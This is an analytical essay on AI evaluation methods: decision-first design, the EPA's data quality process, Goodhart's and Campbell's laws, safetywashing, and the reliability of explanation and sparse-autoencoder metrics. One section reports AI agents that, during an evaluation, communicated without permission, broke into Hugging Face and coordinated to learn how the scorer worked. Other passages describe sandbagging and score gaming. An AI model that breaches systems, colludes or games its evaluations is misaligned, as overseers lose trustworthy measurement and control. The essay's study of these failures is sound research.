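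In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026), evaluators first interview the people who will use a system or live with its effects. They then turn those people's concerns into observable properties and summarize the results in a "Context Brief". In the paper's hypothetical example, a publicly owned rail company is considering an AI tool that ranks job applicants, and staff want to know whether people will rely on it too much. The evaluators therefore need to find out how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the tool's summary before the application itself, which they can't learn by testing the model alone.

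Holmes and colleagues also argue that without this work, evaluations come to depend on "brittle proxies" that drift from what they are supposed to measure. This claim is close to the strong form of the decision-first thesis, but they support it with reasoning and do not follow any evaluation over time. Their method is only partly decision-first. A Context Brief should list decision points, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot. But the sample brief for the rail company lists the points at which recruiters can accept or override a ranking, and no result that would make the company abandon the tool.

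### An older procedure from environmental regulation

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) developed a similar method decades ago for jobs such as sampling soil at polluted sites. It is called the data quality objectives process. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists its seven steps as they stood in 1994:

1. State the problem.
2. Identify the decision.
3. Identify inputs to the decision.
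4. Define the study boundaries.
5. Develop a decision rule.
6. Specify limits on decision errors.
7. Optimize the design for obtaining data.

The planners choose the number of samples last, after deciding how often they can tolerate each kind of mistake. Suppose a site needs cleaning if its soil averages at least 100 parts per million of lead, and individual samples have a standard deviation of 40 parts per million. The planners accept a 5% chance of leaving the site alone when the true average is 100, and a 5% chance of cleaning it needlessly when the true average is 80. They then need 45 samples under the standard formula for comparing an average with a limit. If they can accept a 20% chance of needless cleaning, they need 27.

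AI evaluators could choose the number of runs in the same way, but they would find the earlier steps harder than the EPA does. Chemists know how to measure lead, and regulators can set a limit for it. Nobody has an equally well-established measure of how much a model helps an insider attack a power grid, and a precise error rate is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Unlike soil, a model may also behave differently when someone tests it.

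The EPA found that a process built around decisions did not suit all of its work. The 2000 edition of *Guidance for the Data Quality Objectives Process* covered choices between two opposing conditions and directed research and estimation projects to other planning methods. The 2006 replacement, *Guidance on Systematic Planning Using the Data Quality Objectives Process*, added projects that only estimate a quantity, such as the average level of a pollutant, and renamed the step "Identify the decision" to "Identify the goals of the study".

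### Evidence that anyone follows these steps

No experiment has yet shown that the AI procedures lead to better decisions, but there are some signs that people use them. Gekker and colleagues describe part of their advice as a list of settings they commonly use, though they do not compare the results with those of evaluations designed another way. Holmes and colleagues leave trials in real organizations to future work.

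Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues went a little further with a related method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). The method requires decision-makers to write down the decision, its context, the system and the argument that the system is safe, and to justify their claim to understand all four. They tried it on a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent, and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They report that the exercise led them to revise the decision, the system and the safety argument. This is encouraging, but they were testing their own method, and no real deployment depended on the outcome. They also designed tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case, but did not try them on anyone.

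A team can also complete any of these forms without letting it affect the evaluation. Palia and colleagues warn that their record could become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for completing it rather than for sound reasoning. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of a good evaluation. AI makes this easier because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, it can produce a coherent safety document that nobody behind it really understands.

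Longer forms may make the problem worse. *From More to Better* records a disagreement among the data scientists who wrote it about how much to require before an experiment. Some wanted teams to write down their hypotheses or expected mechanisms in advance. Others replied that this produces false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. One compromise was to ask for a few details and give the team something useful in return, such as an automatic sample size calculation.

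The EPA's process has a much longer record of official use. The US Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management required the process for all significant data collection projects, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The EPA required a section on data quality objectives in the plan for each site. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Had Not Effectively Implemented Its Superfund Quality Assurance Program* (1998) found that managers in Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up hazardous sites, had not applied the policy consistently or given staff adequate direction or tools. The office's separate audit of five cleanups in one region found that the region had not fully used the process and could not ensure that its data were of acceptable quality.

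Superfund managers had legal authority, official guidance and a mature science of measurement, but still often neglected to plan around the decision. AI evaluators have less of all three, so publishing a template is unlikely to change much unless someone checks that teams use it. The Superfund audits examined whether staff followed the process. They cannot show whether following it led to better decisions about what to clean up, which is the most important question.

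## How scores become targets, with and without a decision attached

Planning a test around a decision takes effort, and Superfund managers often skipped it even though they had official guidance. The strong form of the decision-first thesis predicts that when a whole field skips this planning, its scores become easier to improve and less informative. Campbell's law, an idea from research on public policy, predicts almost the opposite, that a number becomes a worse measure because people use it to make decisions. Both predictions concern what happens when people try to raise a score.

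### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants of the law, which often occur together.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, choosing the highest score also selects for random error that raised it. Suppose researchers compare many ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests, and random error in the scores varies as much as the methods' true quality. If both follow a bell curve, half of the winner's expected lead over the average is error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because every proxy is inexact.

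The extremal variant appears when a proxy reaches values far outside the range in which people studied it. Among ordinary models, refusing more harmful requests may be a good sign, but a model with the highest possible refusal rate may also refuse a nurse who asks about drug overdoses.

In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without changing whatever linked it to the goal. If more capable models write longer explanations and also make fewer dangerous mistakes, the two will be correlated. But a developer who trains a weak model to write longer explanations won't reduce its dangerous mistakes.

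In the adversarial variant, someone has a different goal from the evaluator. For example, a developer in a hurry to launch might train its model on leaked test questions. Rewards can cause the same problem. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. If a company pays testers for each flaw they report, some may report fifty versions of the same flaw.

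How much harm this does depends on the errors in the proxy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often the measure is very wrong. For example, an automatic scorer with a bug might grade almost everything correctly but give full marks to one worthless trick, which a thorough search for high scores would find.

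Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects can arise whenever somebody selects for high scores, whether to publish a paper or to get permission to release a model. So Goodhart's law isn't enough to determine whether attaching a decision to a score makes it better or worse.

### Scores that nobody has to act on

When a test informs a stated decision, people can object that it leads to the wrong decision. An authority that blocks a harmless model or clears a dangerous one has a reason to fix the test. When no decision is stated, nobody has said which errors matter, so people judge a benchmark by other standards, such as whether it separates one method from another, gets published or attracts attention. Researchers who want to succeed will then choose metrics that meet those standards.

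One sign of this is that benchmarks rarely distinguish serious failures from trivial ones. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, lists the rarity of severity-weighted scoring as one of the field's limitations. But severity is also hard to score, so the lack of a decision may be only part of the reason.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has warned that safety evaluations can turn impressions into credible-looking numbers. Ngo had already made this complaint about forecasts of AI risk, which have so many adjustable assumptions that a forecaster can get almost any answer. Evaluators also make arbitrary choices, such as the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the scorer and the passing mark. Three options for each of these five would allow 243 versions of a test, and evaluators who expect a certain result could in good faith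 settle on a version that produces it. Ngo therefore favors tests simple enough for onlookers to see that nobody steered the outcome, and thinks people who don't know what action a test should prompt would often do better to work that out first. Ngo presented these points as concerns rather than confident conclusions.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that outside attention rewards dramatic findings about capability. News that a model can do something frightening spreads easily, and the headline is almost as good if the model does it 1% of the time as 50%. Developers may benefit too, since evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking or planning also advertises its skill. Careful measurement of how often a model misbehaves is harder to publicize. Leicht adds that when alarming results don't affect a release, people get used to ignoring them. OpenAI's slowdown over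 Astra shows that a capability result can now have consequences, but the incentive to produce dramatic results remains.

Ngo and Leicht reason about incentives but offer no measurements. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide measurements in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behavior.

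| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to obtain forbidden help | −0.31 |
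| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability or computing power. A developer could raise its score on those benchmarks just by training a bigger model. The paper calls presenting such a gain as safety progress "safetywashing".

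A score that correlates highly with capability can still be useful for some decisions. A buyer who wants the more truthful of two models can use a truthfulness score even if truthfulness comes from general ability. But a funder deciding which safety research to support learns little from it, because the score would have risen with general ability anyway.

Ren and colleagues show that the Brier score's usefulness also depends on what it is used for. The score is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. They think it can work for comparing ways to improve one model's confidence estimates but misleads when comparing different models. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.10. A model that is right 60% of the time and always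 states 60% confidence scores 0.24. The second model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, yet it gets a worse score because it is less accurate.

Most of these results come from a single point in time, so a benchmark that tracks capability now may have done so since its creation. The study does describe one case of drift. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted data proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work shifted to evaluations that tracked capability more closely. That supports the strong thesis, but it is a single example, and the paper doesn't test whether an attached decision would have prevented the drift.

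Later studies found more problems with validity than clear evidence of drift. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a common bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that it can't be determined from the text. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Developers of recent commercial models often report no bias benchmark other than BBQ.

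Desai and colleagues caution that a word like "bias" may refer to several real properties, in which case valid tests could disagree. Their findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024. This fits somewhat better with the benchmarks having been imprecise from the start than with their getting steadily worse, but they did not design the study to detect decay.

A decision attached later can expose flaws that a benchmark's designers had no reason to look for. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could substitute one agent-safety benchmark for another. They compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B scored best on AgentHarm, which credits a model for leaving harmful tasks unfinished, whether it refused or was too weak to finish. The same model came last at recognizing harmless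 activity on R-Judge, where it failed to clear 96% of the harmless records. R-Judge's headline metric also has a more basic flaw. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, beating five of the 21 models tested, but would be useless for deciding which actions to block.

Researchers have also fixed metrics that had no decision attached. Several of the people behind the safetywashing study later separated honesty from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Other researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch excessive caution, which ordinary refusal tests miss. In the 2026 comparison of 56 benchmarks, these measured something distinct from both refusal and capability. Criticism within a field can therefore correct a bad score, and the strong thesis has to explain why this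 wouldn't usually be enough.

### Scores that decide something

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant associate this idea with the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. One of Campbell's examples was a program in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

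School tests provide the best evidence on the law because the United States runs two kinds side by side. Officials use state tests to judge schools and, in some places, teachers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a sample of students and has lower stakes. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states, meaning that gains on high-stakes tests outpaced gains on low-stakes ones.

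*Two Watches*, a 2026 paper by reardon, Ho and Min, compared state test scores with NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, allowing for measurement error. State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. At that rate, the gap would reach 0.25 standard deviations in a decade. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the tests cover rather than cheating or narrow teaching.

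The state tests were still informative. Trends in state and NAEP scores had an estimated correlation of 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, and possibly higher after allowing for other errors. In some cases, a corrected estimate from state results predicted the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP trend did, because states test nearly every student, while NAEP's small samples make its trends noisy.

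Score inflation of this kind harms some decisions more than others. If every developer gains five points by training to a test, a buyer can still rank their models correctly, but a regulator with a fixed passing mark will approve models that should fail. On a dangerous-capability test, developers benefit from low scores instead. A developer could lower its score by making little effort to elicit the capability, without changing the model.

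In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps reexamined data from the late 1980s and found no evidence that high stakes caused inflated school scores, the usual explanation. If anything, there were more artificial gains where stakes were absent. Phelps blames cheating and lax security. If that is right, score inflation depends more on who controls the test than on whether a decision is based on the scores.

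The line between high and low stakes is also blurry. Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, told Tes, a magazine for teachers, that a test can become high-stakes without formal sanctions if teachers think the scores will matter for them.

### When each pressure should dominate

Koretz's point applies to AI benchmarks as well. Ren, Basart and colleagues attribute safetywashing partly to companies that want to look responsible and researchers who want grants. Awarding a grant is a decision, even if the benchmark's designers never mentioned it. Undeclared decisions like this could therefore explain, through Campbell's law, much of the apparent drift in scores with no decision attached. In those cases, decision-first design would make existing stakes explicit and specify which errors matter, rather than add stakes to a neutral measurement. Whether that improves the score should depend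 on three things.

The first is control of the test. A company that writes, runs and scores the test of its own product has the motive and the means to get the result it wants, and it may also be able to revise the threshold. Suppose a developer cares only about cost. Passing honestly would cost $10 million in safety work, training the model to the test would cost $1 million, and getting caught would cost another $20 million. Gaming the test is then cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. An outside tester with secret questions could make gaming more difficult and easier to detect.

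The effect of attaching a decision to an evaluation also depends on who bears the consequences of a wrong result. In Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, a misleadingly good result would have wasted the researchers' own time, which gave them a reason to be honest with themselves. In a release decision, the developer gets the revenue from a launch while the public may suffer most of the harm from a mistake. Attaching a decision should therefore help more in choosing research methods than in approving products, unless liability or regulation makes the developer bear the consequences of its mistakes.

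A test that evaluators can renew is harder to exploit because new questions make memorization less useful, although developers can still train for the general format. OpenAI took this approach for Astra by building a benchmark from recently disclosed software flaws. But renewal makes it harder to track progress over time. Many US states adopted new tests around 2014, and only 17% of the state score trends from 2013 to 2015 were comparable, down from 75% in the previous two years.

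Drift is therefore most likely where researchers choose their own metrics and face no consequences for errors, and the benchmark never changes. Campbell's law should dominate where a company controls a fixed test of its own product and has a lot to gain from the result.

Both effects predict rising scores, so to tell them apart researchers would need an independent private measure of the same property, and would have to follow tests with and without decisions for several years. If the drift claim is right, scores on the tests without decisions should diverge from the private measure faster. If Campbell's law dominates, scores on the tests with decisions should diverge faster, starting after someone attaches the decision. Ideally, researchers would assign decisions to tests at random, since people probably prefer to base decisions on tests that already work well.

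The comparison of state tests with NAEP is a partial version of this study. It supports Campbell's law. It also counts against the strong thesis, because researchers still use the low-stakes test as their reference. But NAEP has a governing board and a careful sampling design, while many AI benchmarks are public files that anyone can train on. The AI studies from 2024 and 2026 compare how benchmarks rank models, not what happens to benchmarks with and without a decision attached.

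### When the model does the optimizing

Campbell wrote about people and institutions, which may take years to learn to exploit a measure, but an AI model can look for weaknesses in a test while taking it.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 appear to have done this. Two staff members of METR, an independent testing organization, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra also said that the agents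 kept coordinating after finding the answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, so the answers alone would not have seemed enough.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records. They warn that this may have introduced errors, so the account of the agents' motives is provisional.

If this account is correct, neither leaving the score out of every official decision nor naming a decision in advance would have protected it, because the agents pursued the score itself, whatever OpenAI intended to do with it. A model that can recognize a test and infer what depends on the result might even have an additional reason to manipulate it. Evaluators therefore have to protect the scorer from the model as well as from the developer. They can also test models for this kind of cheating, as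 OpenAI did before releasing Astra, but that test also needs a scorer.

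## Metrics for explanations of model behavior

Explanation metrics are a good test of the strong thesis because, for years, researchers used them mainly to compare methods in papers, and no product launch or legal approval depended on the scores. Any drift toward uninformative scores should be visible in their history.

The older metrics apply to explanations of a single prediction, such as why a model labeled a film review positive. The newer ones apply to sparse autoencoders.

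### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A common kind of explanation highlights the parts of an input that mattered most to the model's prediction. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) mentions a skin cancer detector that relied on marks left by surgeons. An explanation that highlighted those marks would help a hospital decide whether to buy the detector.

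An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Researchers can't check this directly, because the model's reasoning is what they want the explanation to reveal. Instead, they delete parts of the input and watch how the model's confidence changes. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its chosen label when it reads the whole text x, and let e be the highlighted words. Two popular scores are:

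comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

Both scores come from ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for explanations of language models. ERASER's formula for sufficiency has the opposite sign, but with the sign used above, higher is better for both.

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a review is positive. Its confidence falls to 30% without the highlighted words and is 85% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is −0.05. Adding the two scores cancels out the original confidence, f(x), and leaves the confidence on the highlighted words minus the confidence on everything else, so the sum can't exceed 1.

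A weakness of both scores is that removing words makes a review look abnormal, so the model's confidence may fall even if those words were unimportant.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed how to exploit this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). They put a wrapper around an existing model and trained a detector to recognize whether an input was a complete text, only the highlighted words, or a text with those words removed. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original model, so predictions and explanations on ordinary inputs almost always stay the same. It reports 100% confidence in the label when it detects the highlighted words alone, and 0% when it detects a text without them.

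On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89. Averaged over four methods, the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on the reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on a set of yes-or-no questions. One of the four methods highlighted words at random, yet with the wrapper it scored 0.77 on the reviews, while the best method without the wrapper scored 0.37.

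This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. It shows that someone could deliberately game these scores, not that researchers had been doing so. Basing a decision on the scores could encourage gaming. For example, if a regulator required a minimum comprehensiveness score, a company would have a reason to build such a wrapper.

However, this particular trick would not work on a test designed around the hospital's decision. The hospital could add surgical marks to some images, confirm that the marks change the detector's predictions, and check whether the explanations highlight them. The wrapper could not improve the result because it leaves explanations of ordinary inputs unchanged.

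The metric was hard to repair without such a purpose. Some explanation methods encode the prediction in their choice of highlighted text, for example by highlighting a period when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. To detect this, other researchers had proposed EVAL-X, a set of metrics that use a separate model trained on texts with random words hidden. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways to encode the prediction that still got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

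### Searching for the best score

High scores are also possible without cheating. Zhou and Shah used an averaged version of the two metrics, in which the evaluator removes or restores words one at a time in order of importance. The words in a 19-word sentence, the average length in their data, can be ranked in about 120 quadrillion orders. They used beam search, which builds an order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step.

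The search got a combined score of 0.72, ahead of LIME (0.65) and SHAP (0.58), two widely used explanation methods. Even a minimal version that kept one partial order at a time scored 0.70 and took about half a second, compared with almost five seconds for LIME.

Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search does badly on metrics other than its target. Of four other metrics, it came first on one and was competitive on two. On the fourth, random highlighting beat every real method, which they traced to a flaw in the metric. So this is not a clear case of Goodhart's law.

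If researchers only want high comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they could use the search and stop inventing other methods. If they want something else, they need to say what it is and measure it. Zhou and Shah recommend using the search as a baseline and testing whether explanations are useful in real situations.

### Explanations that people have to use

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a convenient test of explanations with a decision that the explanations could support. Both concerned whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI answered this question incorrectly a quarter of the time. It explained some answers by showing four similar plates and others by listing the ingredients it had recognized.

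In the convenient test, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would answer. In the decision task, people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations and explanations to help.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
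| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The convenient test wrongly predicted which explanation people would prefer when making decisions. It also did not show the difference in how well people caught the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

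They suspect the reason is mental effort. People can't predict the AI's answer without studying the explanation, but when judging food they can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. In a smaller study, 11 people explained their reasoning aloud while judging the food. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people did in the prediction task, perhaps because talking aloud made them think harder.

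This is some of the most direct evidence for the weak form of the decision-first thesis, since the only major change was from predicting the AI's answer to making a decision. But a realistic decision wasn't enough by itself, because people judging the food trusted and preferred the ingredient lists even though they caught fewer mistakes with them. A company that ran the realistic task but measured only satisfaction would have chosen the explanation that made people miss more errors.

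The best explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. When its recommendation was correct, people were right 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If all these rates held for other AIs, people would answer correctly more often with similar plates when the AI is right less than about 83% of the time, and with ingredients when it is more accurate. An organization that considers missed errors especially harmful would set that cutoff higher. The participants were online workers who judged food for a few minutes, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for doctors or judges.

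### The reasons for refusing credit

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines why tests of faithfulness disagree and how to choose between them. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Such conflicts can arise with a sentence that Zhou and Shah use, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." An explanation that highlights only "great" may have high sufficiency, because that word alone supports a positive label. It will have low comprehensiveness, because deleting "great" leaves two other compliments for the model to rely on. The explanation is therefore accurate as a claim that "great" is enough for the prediction, but not as a claim that the prediction depends on it.

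Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests of faithfulness in a common form that specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the model's output counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. The rewritten tests reproduce the original rankings exactly. They conclude that the tests disagree because they measure different quantities, not the same quantity with different errors. More data would therefore not resolve the disagreement. Someone has to decide what the explanation is supposed to claim, which depends on how people will use it.

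Their case study starts from a legal purpose. When an American lender refuses credit, it usually has to send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". Official guidance requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since having to explain a refusal makes it harder for a lender to hide an illegal reason. They should also help applicants correct errors and improve later applications.

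Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history and late payments. A factor's Shapley value is the change in score when that factor switches from the reference profile's value to the applicant's, averaged over every order in which the factors could switch. The notice names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

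The purpose of the notice helps in choosing the reference profile. Suppose an applicant has a three-year credit history, marginally approved applicants have four years, and very strong applicants have fifteen. If the reference is a very strong applicant, the short history may look like the main reason for refusal, even if one more year would make almost no difference to approval. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favor a reference close to the approval threshold, while the bank's researchers illustrated their method with a profile at a favorable 75th percentile. The official guidance accepts comparison with applicants at or just above the passing score, but it also accepts comparison with all applicants, so the case for a reference near the threshold depends more on the notice's purpose than on the rules.

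Knowing the purpose helps less when factors interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 points and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
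| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would count as a reason.

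So a clear legal purpose rules out some metrics but doesn't narrow the choice to one. The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't test whether applicants understand the notices, find more errors or get credit later. Those outcomes would be better evidence than any faithfulness score of whether a notice serves its educational purpose.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and loss recovered

Sparse autoencoders have many more possible uses, and the choice of metric is more open. Researchers hope to use them to detect dangerous requests, control a model's behavior, remove knowledge or find hidden goals.

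A sparse autoencoder takes a list of numbers x, the model's activity at one point inside it, and converts it into a much longer list h of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild x from h. The basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe it, is:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, x̂ is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize

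(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

A larger λ makes fewer features active at once. Researchers usually describe sparsity by L0, the average number of active features, which is often between 20 and 200. Using fewer features generally makes the reconstruction less accurate.

They also measure whether the model still works when the reconstruction replaces its real activity:

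loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's normal error in predicting the next word, H* is its error with the reconstruction, and H₀ is its error when the activity is set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the loss recovered is 95%. Whether that is good enough depends on what information the reconstruction loses. The score is an average over ordinary text, so an autoencoder could score high while discarding information about something rare, such as a disguised harmful request.

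Perfect reconstruction would not guarantee a useful explanation either. In theory, an autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate feature to every possible state of the model. It would be as sparse as possible and reconstruct every state, but it would only catalog the states.

These metrics were practical because researchers could calculate them without human labels and report a better number for every new design. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most improvements to autoencoders pursued better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. They tested more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures and found that this trade-off did not reliably predict the other results. A researcher choosing by reconstruction alone would have rejected the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at several levels. It reconstructed activity slightly less well than the leading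 designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity.

### Interpretability and steering

Another popular metric is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

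The average can mislead because some features are active much more often than others. Suppose an autoencoder has 990 easily described features, each active on 0.1% of words, and 10 incomprehensible ones, each active on half of all words. About 99% of a random sample of features would be interpretable. But on a typical word, about five of the incomprehensible features would be active and only one of the others. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this problem and explored weighting each feature by how often it is active. The right weighting depends on the use. For example, an investigator reading one conversation sees the active features rather than a random sample.

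In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable autoencoders are better for steering, which means changing a model's behavior by amplifying a feature. Amplifying a cake feature, for example, should make the model write about cake. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model graded the steered text on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

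The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable autoencoder was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and there was no clear relationship among the least sparse.

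Interpretability is therefore a weak guide for choosing an autoencoder for steering. Noise may explain part of this, because grading errors in either score would lower the correlation, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A feature can reliably indicate that a text is about cake without being an effective way to make the model write about cake. For people who want to monitor a model, reliable detection matters more than effective steering.

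Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This more than doubled the average steering score on all three models, although the scores stayed below 0.4 out of a possible 2. They report that the correlation with interpretability then disappeared, at −0.07, and conclude that the gap between interpretability and steering performance widens for the most effective steering features. That conclusion is too strong, because the −0.07 is the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selecting features, not the steering score after selection. An autoencoder that steered badly at first could improve by a large percentage and still steer badly. The result does show that interpretability doesn't predict which autoencoders benefit most from selecting features.

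### Benchmarks modeled on practical tasks

If the problem with reconstruction is that it is far removed from any use, an obvious remedy is to base metrics on useful tasks. Karvonen and colleagues did this for two of their measures by adapting a method for removing bias from classifiers.

A classifier trained to identify professions from biographies in which all the doctors are men may learn to use gender as a shortcut. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes the autoencoder features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features most associated with one category, such as one profession. The score is high if the deletion damages the classifier for that category but not the classifiers for other categories.

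In May 2026, Chanin, who had helped create the benchmark, audited six of its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Part of the audit measured noise by scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The last column below shows how large the gap between two autoencoders' scores must be to be reliable when each is scored once.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
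|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection on 113 datasets, using 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 deletions, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. Evaluators can reduce this kind of noise by averaging several runs.

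Averaging would not fix scores that get worse as an autoencoder trains. Chanin trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) each and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 features deleted, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders at the standard setting of 10 deletions.

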